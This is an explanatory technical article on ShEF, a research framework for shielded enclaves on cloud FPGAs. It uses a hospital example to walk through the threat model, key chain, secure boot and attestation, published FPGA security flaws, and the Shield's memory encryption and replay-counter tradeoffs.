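# ShEF: Shielded Enclaves for Accelerators on Cloud FPGAs

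## What a cloud FPGA user has to protect, and from whom

ShEF (Shielded Enclaves for Cloud FPGAs) is a research framework that lets customers run a secret hardware design on secret data in a rented machine without trusting its owner. Mark Zhao and Christos Kozyrakis of Stanford University and Mingyu Gao of Tsinghua University presented it in 2022 at ASPLOS, a computer architecture and systems conference, and released the code as open source. It is for FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose logic circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture. Cloud companies rent out FPGAs for work such as genome analysis, financial modelling and neural networks, much of which involves confidential records.

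A customer who sends such records to a cloud server relies on many people. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2022) lists the developers and operators of the hardware, the operating system, the storage and database systems and the identity service, plus every employee with physical access to the machine. The paper's 2021 preprint puts the Linux kernel alone at 25 million lines of code. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but the data must be decrypted before a circuit can compute on it. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data that stays encrypted, but it requires far too much computation for most real applications.

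As a running example, take a hospital that wants to run a diagnostic neural network on its patients' scans. A specialist company designed the network as an FPGA circuit and wants to keep the design secret. The hospital owns no FPGAs, so it rents one.

### The chip, the bitstream and the Shell

An FPGA is a grid of small logic blocks joined by programmable switches. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (Ahmed, Mandebi and colleagues, 2022) describes each block as a few lookup tables, storage cells and selectors, which together can perform any small logical function. A binary file called the bitstream sets the contents of every block and the position of every switch, so loading a different bitstream turns the chip into a different circuit. With partial reconfiguration, a partial bitstream rewrites one region of the chip while the rest keeps running. The circuit the customer loads is the accelerator, hardware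 specialised for one kind of computation, here the diagnostic network.

Zhao and colleagues took Amazon's EC2 F1 service as their model of a cloud FPGA. Amazon opened a preview of F1 in November 2016. An F1 customer got one, two or eight Xilinx Virtex UltraScale+ VU9P chips. Each chip had its own 64 GB of DDR4 memory and a dedicated high-speed link (PCIe x16) to a host CPU.

Two partial bitstreams configured each F1 chip, one from the customer containing the accelerator and one from Amazon containing the Shell. The Shell is the provider's permanent logic on the FPGA and runs the whole time the chip is in use. Zhao and colleagues compare it to an operating system. It gives the accelerator virtual versions of the peripherals and debugging ports, and it stops a malicious customer's circuit from damaging the chip. The designer connects the accelerator's inputs and outputs to the Shell's standard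 interfaces, because the chip offers no others. A program on the host CPU then starts the accelerator and moves data in and out.

So an unprotected scan from the hospital would sit in the host's memory, cross the PCIe link, pass through the Shell into the FPGA's memory, and pass through the Shell again on its way to the accelerator. The diagnosis would come back by the same route. Whoever runs the machine could read or change either one at any of those points.

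AWS no longer offers F1. AWS's *F2 FPGA Development Kit Overview* gives 20 December 2025 as its retirement date, and before then only customers who had used F1 between December 2023 and December 2024 could launch it. *Amazon EC2 高速コンピューティングインスタンスの仕様*, the Japanese edition of AWS's current list of accelerated machines, includes F1's successor, F2, but not F1. F2 became generally available in December 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 instances, featuring up to 8 FPGAs, are generally available* (2024), and AWS extended it to Frankfurt, Tokyo, Seoul and central Canada in November 2025.

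F2 uses a chip from the same UltraScale+ family, the VU47P. AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* lists 16 GiB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 64 GiB of DDR4 for each chip. According to AWS's current developer guide, every F2 chip still has a Shell, alongside a region for the customer's logic that gets 88% of the FPGA's resources. The problem ShEF addresses therefore also exists on F2. However, the published cloud measurements come from F1, and anyone repeating them on F2 would first have to adapt the code to its Shell.

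The hospital example is close to how people already use these machines. AstraZeneca's genomics centre processes human genomes on Amazon's FPGAs with DRAGEN, an accelerated pipeline from the sequencing company Illumina. In *Evaluating next‑generation cloud compute for large‑scale genomic processing*, Pillai, Powers and colleagues compared the two generations on 11 samples and reported runs up to about 60% faster on F2 at roughly 70% lower cost. They tested speed, cost and whether the outputs matched, but not whether the data stayed confidential from the cloud provider.

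### What a trusted execution environment provides

ShEF is a trusted execution environment (TEE): an environment that hardware isolates, so that code and data stay protected from the machine's operator. Intel SGX and ARM TrustZone are well-known TEEs for CPUs. Zhao and colleagues build on five parts that all TEEs share:

1. The root of trust is a secret held in the chip, normally a private key, on which every later check depends.
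2. Secure boot starts from that secret and takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each component as it loads, up to and including the customer's application.
3. Remote attestation turns the fingerprints into a cryptographic proof, which tells a distant party what hardware, software and design are running.
4. Secure storage and I/O carry confidential data into the environment and back out in encrypted form.
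5. Isolated execution keeps the rest of the system from interfering while the application runs.

If the hospital sends its scans before the attestation proof has been checked, it may be encrypting them for an impostor. *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, found that most current offerings still require customers to rely on the provider for attestation, even though the usual TEE threat model treats the provider as untrusted. In ShEF, the company that designed the accelerator checks the proof, and the provider has no part in checking it.

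### Why the CPU methods do not carry over

Zhao and colleagues do not rely on a TEE on the host CPU to attest the FPGA, because researchers have repeatedly broken SGX and because a security mechanism fixed in silicon is hard to repair once the chip has shipped. Relying on the CPU would be simpler, and several earlier accelerator TEEs did so. Securing the FPGA independently of the CPU raises three difficulties.

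A CPU TEE proves its identity by signing with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. FPGAs ship without such an asymmetric key pair. Xilinx and Intel designed their FPGA security for customers in areas such as defence and networking, where a single developer has the chip in a secure facility before sending it into the field. That developer loads a symmetric AES key and the fingerprint of a public key, which a built-in processor, the Security Processor Block (SPB), later uses to decrypt and check the bitstream. This works well when the owner and the developer are the same trusted party. But the hospital never touches the chip, and it can't share an AES key with everyone who needs to check the chip's identity, because anyone holding that key could also forge the proof. ShEF therefore has to build its attestation on top of the AES key the chip supports.

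The customer also has to protect data from the Shell. On a CPU, secure and insecure programs take turns on the same processor, and SGX adds instructions that let a program reach the security hardware without going through the operating system. Circuits on an FPGA sit side by side and have no such instructions. The accelerator can reach only the ports that the Shell exposes, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that "any and all I/O ports are untrusted". Data therefore has to be encrypted before it leaves the customer's region of the chip. Many designs put an isolating layer at that boundary. According to *BOLT* (2025), the chip's manufacturer or a trusted vendor typically supplies this layer as an extension behind the standard shell. In ShEF, the layer is the Shield, configurable logic that encrypts and authenticates traffic between the accelerator and the Shell. The accelerator's designer compiles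 it into the design.

The last difficulty is that accelerators use memory in very different ways. A Bitcoin miner takes in a few dozen bytes and returns four, so it needs protection only for a handful of registers. A neural network streams in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, in large blocks. Graph processing accesses memory in an unpredictable order. Zhao and colleagues argue that one fixed scheme would either waste circuitry on protection that some accelerators don't need or fail to meet the speed and security demands of others. A heavy enough fixed scheme could protect every accelerator, but it would slow them down, and people rent FPGAs for speed.

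### Four parties and what each could do

ShEF distinguishes four parties. The Manufacturer makes the chip and installs its keys. The cloud provider owns the data centre and the Shell. The IP (intellectual property) Vendor designs the accelerator and verifies the chip's attestation report. The Data Owner rents the FPGA and supplies the sensitive data. One organisation can be both IP Vendor and Data Owner, but the split matches an existing market. When AWS (2016) launched F1, it already let developers sell finished FPGA designs to other customers.

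In the example the hospital is the Data Owner and the specialist company is the IP Vendor. With no protection in place, each party could do damage:

- The cloud provider, a dishonest employee or an intruder with administrator rights could copy the scans, the results and the network's weights. They could also alter a weight or a scan so that the diagnosis comes out wrong, or return an old result in place of the current one.
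- The hospital could try to reverse-engineer the vendor's circuit from an unencrypted bitstream, or pass the file to a competitor.
- The IP Vendor could hide a leak in the circuit and collect patient data from every hospital that runs it, or make the network give false results.
- The Manufacturer could build a back door into the chip, or use its copies of the keys to pass off a fake chip as a real one. That would expose the scans and the design together.

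ShEF is meant to protect against the cloud provider, and encrypting the bitstream hides the circuit from the hospital as well. It doesn't protect against a dishonest Manufacturer or IP Vendor, so the Data Owner has to trust both. Trusting the vendor is more uncomfortable because the hospital receives an encrypted design that it can't inspect. Attestation can show that this is the design the vendor released, but not that the vendor built it honestly. Zhao and colleagues advise taking accelerators only from trusted vendors, which leaves the hospital to rely on contracts, audits and reputation.

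The provider doesn't have to trust its customers. The Shell already guards the machine against hostile circuits, and the provider can read the source code of ShEF's Security Kernel, the small program that attests the FPGA and loads the accelerator. The provider and the Manufacturer do have to cooperate, because the boot process needs new keys and a new start-up sequence on the provider's machines. AWS did not allow this, so the researchers demonstrated the boot process on their own board and ran only the Shield on F1.

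### The threat model

A threat model lists what an attacker can do and what the defender assumes. The attacker here wants to read or alter the accelerator's code and data. The first three columns below follow Zhao and colleagues, and the last applies their assumptions to the hospital.

| Element | Status | Detail | For the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | Attacker controls it | Operating system, hypervisor and drivers; ShEF does not rely on any CPU TEE | The program that forwards scans must see only encrypted data |
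| Shell | Attacker controls it | All of the accelerator's ports lead to it | The provider's own logic may record or change traffic |
| Off-chip memory and HBM | Attacker can read and alter it | By probing the memory bus or through the Shell | Weights and scans need encryption and tamper checks |
| FPGA after manufacture | Attacker has physical control | Includes debug and programming ports | A technician may attach equipment to the board |
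| Chip package, supply chain, Manufacturer | Trusted | Secrets inside the package stay secret | A back door in the silicon defeats everything |
| IP Vendor and design tools | Trusted | The vendor works in a secure environment | A hidden leak in the circuit goes unnoticed |
| Side channels | Partly covered | Tools against some attacks; timing is left to the IP Vendor | Running time might reveal something about a scan |
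| Denial of service | Excluded | The provider can cut the power | Diagnoses may arrive late or never |
| Covert channels | Excluded | Follows from trust in the design tools | Secret signalling by the circuit is out of scope |
| Attacks on the provider | Excluded | The Shell already handles them | Not the hospital's concern |

Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker may own the board, probe its wires and swap its memory, but can't get at what is inside the chip's package. The exception is HBM, which is inside the package but counts as exposed because the Shell could intercept its traffic. This is relevant to F2, where every FPGA has HBM.

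The list of attackers does not include other tenants. Ahmed and colleagues report that commercial providers avoid splitting one FPGA between customers because of the security risks, so the hospital would share the chip only with the Shell.

ShEF leaves out denial of service, which is easy to defend because cryptography can't keep a machine running after its owner switches it off. Zhao and colleagues add that the provider loses revenue when an FPGA sits idle. A hospital with urgent cases would still need somewhere else to run the network.

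Side channels are a more serious gap. They leak information through by-products of computation, such as power draw, running time or the pattern of memory accesses. ShEF includes countermeasures against power analysis and against attacks that observe memory accesses, but how much a circuit leaks depends largely on its own logic. For example, the vendor would have to make sure that the network takes as long to process a healthy scan as a diseased one.

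ShEF's assumption that the design tools can be trusted fits badly with how AWS works. In ShEF, the IP Vendor compiles and encrypts the bitstream on its own secure workstation. On F1, according to the instructions published with the ShEF code, the developer had to upload an intermediate file, from which AWS built the final bitstream. AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide* describes the same kind of intermediate file as the starting point on F2. An answer on AWS's help forum, *AWS AFI generated by F1 instance*, says that AWS stores the finished bitstreams encrypted and gives nobody access to them, including the customer. That may well keep outsiders away from the design, but the vendor has to trust AWS on this. To get ShEF's guarantees, the vendor would need a provider willing to load a bitstream that the provider cannot read.

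## How to establish that the right design is running on a genuine chip

Before the hospital sends a scan, someone has to confirm that the rented machine contains a real FPGA, that an unaltered Security Kernel controls it, and that it is running the circuit the specialist company released. ShEF does this using a chain of keys that starts with an AES key inside the chip.

### The keys

Some of these keys are symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts. The device, Attestation, Verification and Shield keys are public-private pairs. The public halves can be shared freely, so for these pairs the last column covers theft of the private half.

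| Key | Who creates it | Where it is | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES device key | Manufacturer | Fuses or battery-backed memory in the chip | Decrypt the SPB firmware and take the private device key |
| Private device key | Manufacturer | Inside the encrypted SPB firmware | Pass off another machine as this chip |
| Attestation Key | SPB firmware, at boot | The Security Kernel's private memory | Forge reports from this chip and work out its Session Keys |
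| Verification Key | IP Vendor, for each attestation | The vendor's server | Work out one Session Key |
| Session Key | IP Vendor and Security Kernel jointly | Both ends of their connection | Read the Bitstream Encryption Key |
| Bitstream Encryption Key | IP Vendor | The vendor's server, then the Security Kernel | Copy the circuit and take the private Shield key out of it |
| Shield Encryption Key | IP Vendor | Inside the accelerator's encrypted bitstream | Turn any customer's Load Key back into a Data Encryption Key |
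| Data Encryption Key | Data Owner | The Data Owner's computer and the Shield | Read and forge that customer's data |
| Load Key | Data Owner | Passes through the untrusted host | Nothing without the private Shield key |

The Load Key is really a sealed envelope: it is the Data Encryption Key, encrypted with the public Shield key.

The Manufacturer can further protect the AES device key by encrypting it with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a value that arises from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. It must also publish each chip's public device key through a certificate authority. Englund and Lindskog (2020), in *Secure acceleration on cloud-based FPGAs*, had already proposed making the chip manufacturer the root of trust for rented FPGAs.

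### Secure boot

When the hospital asks for the accelerator, the provider's driver resets the FPGA. According to Zhao and colleagues, the chip then starts up as follows:

1. The SPB runs its BootROM, which is code fixed in the silicon. The BootROM loads the SPB firmware from disk and decrypts it with the AES device key. The firmware contains the private device key.
2. The firmware reads the Security Kernel from external storage and computes its fingerprint, or hash, `H(SecKrnl)`.
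3. The firmware signs this hash with the private device key. It feeds the result into a key generator as the seed, and the generator produces the Attestation Key pair.
4. The firmware signs a certificate that ties the new key to the kernel: `σ_SecKrnl = Sign_DeviceKey(H(SecKrnl), AttestKey_pub)`.
5. The firmware loads the kernel onto a dedicated processor and puts the Attestation Key pair and the certificate in that processor's private memory.

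The Attestation Key therefore depends on both the chip and the exact kernel. These steps don't stop a doctored kernel from starting, but it would get a different Attestation Key and a certificate with its own hash, and the IP Vendor would reject it later. The kernel never receives the device keys, so a malicious one can't leak them. The signature from step 3 must also stay secret, because anyone who had it could run the same generator to get the private key.

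The dedicated processor can be a core built into the chip or a "soft" one made from the FPGA's logic. For a soft core, the firmware hashes the core's bitstream along with the kernel.

### The attestation messages

The hospital opens an ordinary encrypted connection (TLS) to the vendor's server. The vendor and the Security Kernel then exchange messages through the host, which they don't trust:

1. The vendor picks a random number `n`, creates a Verification Key pair, and sends `n` and the public half to the kernel.
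2. The kernel hashes the encrypted accelerator bitstream. It also combines the vendor's public Verification Key with its own private Attestation Key to get the Session Key. The vendor can compute the same Session Key from the opposite halves, while an eavesdropper who sees only the public halves can't (this is Diffie-Hellman key exchange). The kernel signs the Session Key, which gives `σ_SessionKey`.
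3. The kernel assembles the report `α = (n, H(Enc(Accelerator)), AttestKey_pub, H(SecKrnl), σ_SecKrnl)`, signs it with the Attestation Key, and sends the report and both signatures.
4. The vendor checks everything. If it is satisfied, it sends the Bitstream Encryption Key, encrypted with the Session Key.
5. The kernel decrypts the bitstream in on-chip memory and loads the accelerator next to the Shell, which it loaded earlier.
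6. The vendor gives the hospital the public Shield key. The hospital creates a Data Encryption Key and computes `LoadKey = Enc_ShieldKey_pub(DataEncKey)`. The host passes the Load Key to the Shield, which opens it with the private Shield key.

Each check in step 4 stops a different attack:

- The vendor checks `σ_SecKrnl` against the public device key that the Manufacturer certified. This stops a software imitation or a counterfeit chip.
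- It looks up `H(SecKrnl)` in a public list of approved kernels, which stops a genuine chip with a doctored kernel from obtaining the bitstream key.
- It checks the signature on `α` with the public Attestation Key, so the host can't alter the report on the way.
- It compares `n` with the number it sent. This stops a replay attack, in which the host returns an old but valid report.
- It compares the bitstream hash with its own, which stops the provider from substituting another circuit.
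- It checks `σ_SessionKey`, which stops a man in the middle from setting up separate keys with each side.

The hospital gets its assurance indirectly, without checking a signature from the chip. The vendor releases the bitstream key only after the checks, and only a Shield inside the decrypted bitstream can open the Load Key.

### The prototype

Zhao and colleagues implemented the whole process on an Ultra96, a small development board with a Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+ chip. They burned an AES key into the chip's fuses and embedded the private device key in the encrypted firmware. The Security Kernel ran on one of the chip's built-in Cortex-R5 cores, using only on-chip memory, and kept running to monitor the programming and debug ports. With a Bitcoin accelerator, the process took 5.1 seconds from power-on to a loaded bitstream. The delay seems acceptable, since cloud virtual machines commonly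 take more than 40 seconds to boot and F1 took about 6.2 seconds just to load a bitstream.

Because Amazon did not allow this boot process, all the F1 measurements assume correct boot and attestation. The Virtex chips in F1 have no built-in Cortex-R5, so the kernel would need a soft core. The Ultra96 result is good evidence that the protocol can run on real hardware, but not that it can run on the kind of chip that clouds rent out. Zhao and colleagues published the boot code, but its documentation and build scripts are unfinished, and trying it requires physical access to a board and permanently programming keys into it.

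### What one stolen key would expose

The vendor compiles one bitstream for all its customers, so every copy contains the same private Shield key. Zhao and colleagues do not analyse what happens if someone extracts that key, but the protocol implies that the design lacks forward secrecy. Every Load Key for the accelerator passes through a provider's host. A provider that had recorded the Load Keys and the encrypted traffic could use the extracted key to decrypt all of that traffic, for every hospital that ever used the network on its machines. The hospitals use new Data Encryption Keys each time, but this doesn't help, because each one is encrypted with the same long-lived public key.

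The attacker could also use a different chip from the hospital's. Anyone who extracts the AES device key from a single FPGA can decrypt that chip's firmware, take the private device key and produce a valid report on an ordinary computer. If they are a customer of the vendor, the vendor will then send them the Bitstream Encryption Key, which decrypts the bitstream containing the private Shield key. So one compromised chip could expose every customer of an accelerator. The Manufacturer could revoke the chip's certificate once it learned of the theft, and the vendor could compile a new bitstream with a new key, but neither step would protect sessions already recorded.

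A new key pair for each session, created on the chip and included in the attestation report, would fix the problem of old recordings. In *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the chip similarly creates a temporary key pair at every boot. This may be harder on a plain FPGA because, as Shen and colleagues note, FPGA platforms typically have no accessible secure source of randomness.

A stolen root key is also hard to replace if it is stored in fuses, as it was in the Ultra96 prototype. Shen and colleagues consider revoking such a key infeasible unless the designer left spare fuses. A key in battery-backed memory can be erased and rewritten.

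In ShEF's protocol the IP Vendor verifies the report, although *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) summarises ShEF as if the user did. The hospital can't tell whether the vendor made the checks. The vendor's server also has to be online whenever the hospital starts the accelerator, and the vendor learns which chip each customer is using and when. A hospital that designs its own accelerator avoids these problems because it is its own IP Vendor. For everyone else, sending the report to the Data Owner too would be an easy improvement.

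### Published attacks on the chips

ShEF assumes that the chip's own start-up security is sound. Zhao and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that many mission-critical products use the same security. Researchers have found several flaws in the start-up security, some before ShEF appeared and some after.

The Ultra96's chip family, Zynq UltraScale+, has a start-up mode called "encrypt only", which All About Circuits' *Security Flaw Found in Xilinx Zinc UltraScale+ Encrypt Only Secure Boot* describes as an alternative to the hardware root of trust. Pilkey (2019), in *hardware security team says flawed secure boot schemes becoming too common*, reported that F-Secure's researchers had found two flaws in how this mode reads the headers of the start-up files. An attacker could change control fields and make the chip boot incorrectly. One of the flaws is permanent, and GCVE's *CVE-2019-5478*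 (2019) still lists the weakness as "Not Fixed".

Zhao and colleagues write that the BootROM decrypts the firmware with the AES key but mention no signature check, so it is unclear whether their prototype used the "encrypt only" mode. A new implementation should avoid that mode. *Secure Boot* (2025), from AMD, which now owns Xilinx, describes a root of trust based on 4096-bit RSA signatures, with AES encryption also available. The Manufacturer could therefore both sign and encrypt ShEF's firmware.

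Using signatures without encryption also fails. In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) fed automatically generated bitstreams to an UltraScale+ chip whose fuses allowed only RSA-signed designs. Two of the 32,768 test files started the chip despite an invalid signature. The flaw lets an attacker load any unencrypted design on any UltraScale or UltraScale+ FPGA. It is in the silicon and can't be patched, but a fuse that makes the chip accept only encrypted bitstreams blocks the attack. AMD confirms in its *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) that the flaw affects devices that use RSA authentication without enforcing encryption.

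*JustSTART* breaks authenticity but doesn't reveal keys, and its discoverers tried and failed to extend it to decryption. An impostor design loaded this way would still lack the private device key, so it could not produce a report that the vendor would accept. ShEF should survive this attack if whoever prepares the chips sets the right fuses. Ender and colleagues recommend enforcing both encryption and authentication, because the earlier Starbleed attack targeted encryption. In *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2020), Ender, Moradi and Paar used Starbleed to make older 7-Series and Virtex-6 chips decrypt their own bitstreams, which took 3 hours 42 minutes for one model. They judged UltraScale's encryption to be a new design.

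*JustSTART* mentions in passing that FPGAs have an internal configuration port, the ICAP, which lacks most security features because the chip treats it as trusted. Logic on the chip can use this port to read back the loaded design, even if the bitstream arrived encrypted. This may matter more for ShEF than the paper's main attack, because ShEF's untrusted Shell is logic on the same chip as the accelerator. If the Shell could use the ICAP, the provider could read the accelerator's design and the private Shield key with it. The Security Kernel monitors the programming ports, but Zhao and colleagues do not say whether this includes the ICAP, and the attestation report contains no hash of the Shell. Anyone building ShEF would have to make sure that the kernel blocks the Shell from using the ICAP.

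Two recent flaws are in firmware, so AMD could address both in its 2025.2 tools. The Zynq chips have a platform management unit (PMU), whose firmware performs cryptographic operations for other processors on request. AMD's *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware* explains that this firmware did not check whether the requesting processor was allowed to use the memory addresses it supplied. AMD's *Missing Use of the Secure Flag in Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Trusted Firmware* (2025) describes a related flaw, in which the PMU received no indication of whether a request came from secure or non-secure software.

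ShEF's prototype ran its firmware on the PMU, and its kernel requested cryptographic operations through the same kind of channel. The prototype was therefore probably exposed to the first flaw if untrusted software ran on the chip's other cores. AMD recommends switching these services off for older tools, but ShEF cannot produce attestation reports without them. A new implementation would have to use the 2025.2 firmware, turn on the memory check and define the permitted address ranges, because the check does nothing until it is configured.

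Attacks on the hardware itself are harder to rule out. *Patching FPGAs* (2024) cites a side-channel analysis of the Zynq UltraScale+ encryption engine and a study that used a laser to extract keys from UltraScale chips. More recent attacks use static side channels, which let an attacker read data from a chip whose clock has stopped. *Chypnosis* (2025) does this by lowering the supply voltage, and *Chypothermia* (2026) by freezing the clock. AMD published a security brief on *Chypnosis* and, in June 2026, acknowledged the report on *Chypothermia*. *NonSense* (2026) examines the insecurity of FPGA anti-tamper sensors, which is relevant to ShEF because its kernel relies on the chip's built-in monitors to detect physical attacks.

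ShEF's threat model excludes attackers who can get inside the chip's package, so the most invasive of these attacks fall outside it. But the suspected attacker is the provider, which has the chips in its own building for years. AMD's advice on a September 2026 finding about 7-Series chips, given in *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (2026), is to "treat physical possession of the device as out-of-scope for bitstream-confidentiality guarantees". A cloud customer can't follow that advice, because someone else always possesses the device. One extracted key could expose all of an accelerator's customers, so an expensive laboratory attack on a single chip might be worthwhile.

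### Encrypted designs and the provider's right to inspect

Customers want to encrypt their bitstreams, while providers want to inspect what they load onto their hardware, a conflict Zeitouni and colleagues described in 2021. Zhao and colleagues rely on the Shell, which controls a circuit's inputs and outputs, to protect the provider. But a circuit might also do damage from within, for example by drawing too much power, so a provider has reason to want additional protection.

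Amazon builds the final bitstream itself, which lets it inspect every design but undermines ShEF. The developer's upload would include the private Shield key, so Amazon could read the traffic that the Shield is supposed to hide. The vendor also couldn't calculate the hash it needs for attestation, because it would never have the final file.

One possible compromise is that the Security Kernel could scan the design for forbidden structures and report only whether the design passed. The provider can audit the kernel, which has access to the decrypted bitstream before loading it. ShEF does not include such a scanner, and someone would have to show that it catches enough harmful circuits to satisfy a provider.

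### Other choices of trust anchor

A 2026 survey from the NDSS security conference found that 42 of 51 accelerator TEEs depend on a TEE in the host's CPU. ShEF is one of the nine that do not. The survey's table places ShEF's root of trust and Shield in separate hardware on the accelerator's board, but ShEF puts both on the FPGA itself.

| Design | Trust anchor on the CPU | Root of trust for the FPGA | Test hardware |
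|---|---|---|---|
| ShEF (2022) | None | AES device key and private device key | Ultra96 |
| SGX-FPGA (2021) | Intel SGX enclave | PUF | ADM-PCIE-7V3 |
| Salus (2024) | Intel SGX enclave | Hardware root of trust on the accelerator | Alveo U200 |
| T-Edge (2024) | Arm TrustZone | Device key derived from a burned-in symmetric key | ZCU106 |

An SGX enclave has attestation built in, but it is exposed to the attacks on SGX that ShEF was designed to avoid. *SoK* adds that joint attestation requires everyone to trust the CPU manufacturer fully, and that its central service may learn which accelerators customers use and how they configured them. *SoK* recommends either separating the two attestations, as ShEF already does, or adding privacy protections.

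T-Edge is for chips that combine Arm cores and an FPGA. TrustZone divides the Arm side into a secure and a normal world, and only software in the secure world can reach the FPGA. T-Edge doesn't encrypt the link between the Arm cores and the FPGA because it never leaves the chip, and Shen and colleagues criticise ShEF for spending FPGA resources and time on encryption between the processor and the FPGA. Attestation added 41.65 milliseconds to a boot of about 2.1 seconds and had no measurable effect on throughput. The user checks the attestation report directly, without relying on the application's developer. Standard TrustZone does not encrypt external memory, so an attacker with physical access could read data there that ShEF's Shield would encrypt. T-Edge won't work on a cloud FPGA that is separate from its host CPU.

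Shen and colleagues checked their protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks. The ShEF paper gives only an informal security argument. Modeling ShEF in ProVerif would be a sensible next step, especially to check what an attacker with old recordings could learn after stealing the Shield key. This would not cover flaws in the silicon or the firmware, because the model would have to assume there are none.

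## How to configure the Shield, and what it costs

After attestation, the Shield holds the hospital's Data Encryption Key and can protect the accelerator's traffic. The IP Vendor decides at design time how the Shield protects each part of memory, and a poor choice can make an accelerator take almost four times as long to run.

### The register and memory interfaces

The Shield offers an accelerator the same two kinds of connection as the Shell, so the vendor can connect an existing design to the Shield instead.

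The register interface carries commands and small amounts of data. Registers are small storage slots with addresses. A host program typically starts a job by writing the scan's location, the result's destination and then a start signal to a few of them. With the Shield, the host only forwards messages that are already encrypted and carry a MAC tag, a short keyed checksum for detecting changes to the data. The Shield checks the tag, decrypts the value and stores it where the accelerator can read it. It also encrypts and tags register values before the host reads them.

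The address of a register can also reveal which command the hospital is sending, so the vendor can send all messages to one common address and put the real address inside the encrypted part. The ShEF repository on GitHub has separate modules for secured and unsecured register access, and the vendor has to include the secured one.

The memory interface gives the accelerator access to the FPGA's DRAM. The accelerator requests data in bursts, each covering consecutive addresses. Zhao and colleagues note that the same interface could also protect PCIe traffic.

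### One read and one write

The Shield divides memory into chunks and encrypts and tags each chunk as a unit. If the hospital's network needs some of its weights, the read goes as follows:

1. The accelerator sends a burst request. The Shield's burst decoder looks up the address in a map of memory regions and passes the request to the engine set for that region. An engine set is a group of encryption and authentication engines, with an optional buffer and optional counters.
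2. The engine set looks in its buffer, which holds decrypted data on the chip. If the chunk is there, the accelerator gets it without any access to DRAM.
3. Otherwise the engine set fetches the whole chunk and its 16-byte tag from DRAM, through the Shell.
4. It decrypts the chunk and checks the tag in parallel.
5. It puts the plaintext in the buffer and hands the accelerator the part it asked for.

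A write takes the same route to the buffer. The engine set normally fetches the old chunk first, because the accelerator may be changing only part of it. If the accelerator writes a region once and never reads it, the vendor can have the engine set skip this fetch and start from zeros. The new data stays in the buffer until the engine set needs the space. It then encrypts the chunk, computes a tag over the ciphertext and writes both to DRAM.

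The tag covers the chunk's address and contents, so the check fails if the provider changes a chunk or moves it elsewhere in memory. Zhao and colleagues do not describe what the Shield does when the check fails. A vendor should find out before relying on the Shield, since a diagnostic network ought to stop rather than process altered data.

### Regions, chunks and engines

The vendor sets the Shield's options in a parameter file before compiling the design. Changing them later requires a new bitstream, which took 3 to 4 hours to build for each of the published benchmarks.

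The vendor first divides memory into regions, because every other choice applies to one region at a time. A neural network reads its weights in large blocks and never changes them. It reads and writes feature maps, the intermediate results passed between layers, in small pieces. Separate engine sets let the vendor treat weights and feature maps differently.

The next choice is the chunk size, which can be anything from one byte to the whole memory. Small chunks need more tags, while large ones make the Shield fetch data that the accelerator did not request. The table shows this tradeoff for a few sizes, and its last column gives the on-chip memory the Shield would need to keep a one-byte counter for every chunk in the F1 chip's 64 GB.

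| Chunk size | Extra storage for tags | Bytes fetched for a 64-byte read | One-byte counters for 64 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 25% | 80 | 1 GB |
| 512 bytes | 3.1% | 528 | 128 MB |
| 4 KB | 0.4% | 4,112 | 16 MB |

For encryption, the vendor chooses between 128-bit and 256-bit AES keys and sets the speed of each AES engine. An engine spends much of its time looking up values in a 256-byte table, the S-box, and the vendor can speed it up by making up to 16 copies of this table so that lookups run in parallel. Going from four copies to 16 increases the engine's use of the FPGA's lookup tables by only 19%, from 2,435 to 2,898.

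The vendor can choose either HMAC or PMAC for the tags. The Shield's HMAC engine uses the hash function SHA-256, which processes a chunk one 64-byte block at a time, so a 4 KB chunk takes at least 64 consecutive steps, however many engines the vendor adds. PMAC uses AES and can process a chunk's blocks in parallel. Its engine is also smaller, with 2,545 lookup tables compared with 3,926 for HMAC, so HMAC has few advantages for large chunks.

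Buffers help when an accelerator accesses the same data repeatedly. They use on-chip memory, and the F1 chip has at most 382 megabits (about 48 MB) of it.

### Replay counters

A valid tag shows that a chunk is genuine, but not that it is the latest version. If the accelerator writes the same chunk twice, the provider can save the first version with its tag and return it later. CPU TEEs often prevent this with a Merkle tree, in which each tag covers the tags below it and only the top one has to stay on the chip. To read a chunk, the processor checks every level above it, which means 14 levels in a binary tree over 16,384 chunks. CPUs keep much of the tree in their caches, but an FPGA design would have to fetch every level from DRAM.

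The Shield supports a variant of these trees and also a simpler method, which keeps an on-chip counter for each chunk that the accelerator rewrites. The engine set adds one to `ctr_i` each time it writes chunk `i` to DRAM, and the tag becomes `MAC(i, ciphertext_i, ctr_i)`. An old version of the chunk fails the check because its tag was computed with an old counter value. The only extra DRAM access is for the tag.

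Storing the counters in the chip's own memory works well for small regions. DNNWeaver, a neural-network accelerator that Zhao and colleagues tested, has about 1 MB of feature maps. Split into 64-byte chunks, these need 16,384 counters, which take 16 KB at one byte each. Counters for all 64 GB of off-chip memory at that chunk size would need about 20 times the chip's memory. With 4 KB chunks, they would take up a third of it.

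A one-byte counter repeats after only 256 writes. Unless the Shield changes keys or stops before then, the provider could save a chunk, wait for 256 writes and return the old version with a valid tag. If DNNWeaver writes a chunk once per run and a run takes 5 milliseconds, the wait would be 1.3 seconds. Four-byte counters would take 64 KB and repeat after about eight months at that rate.

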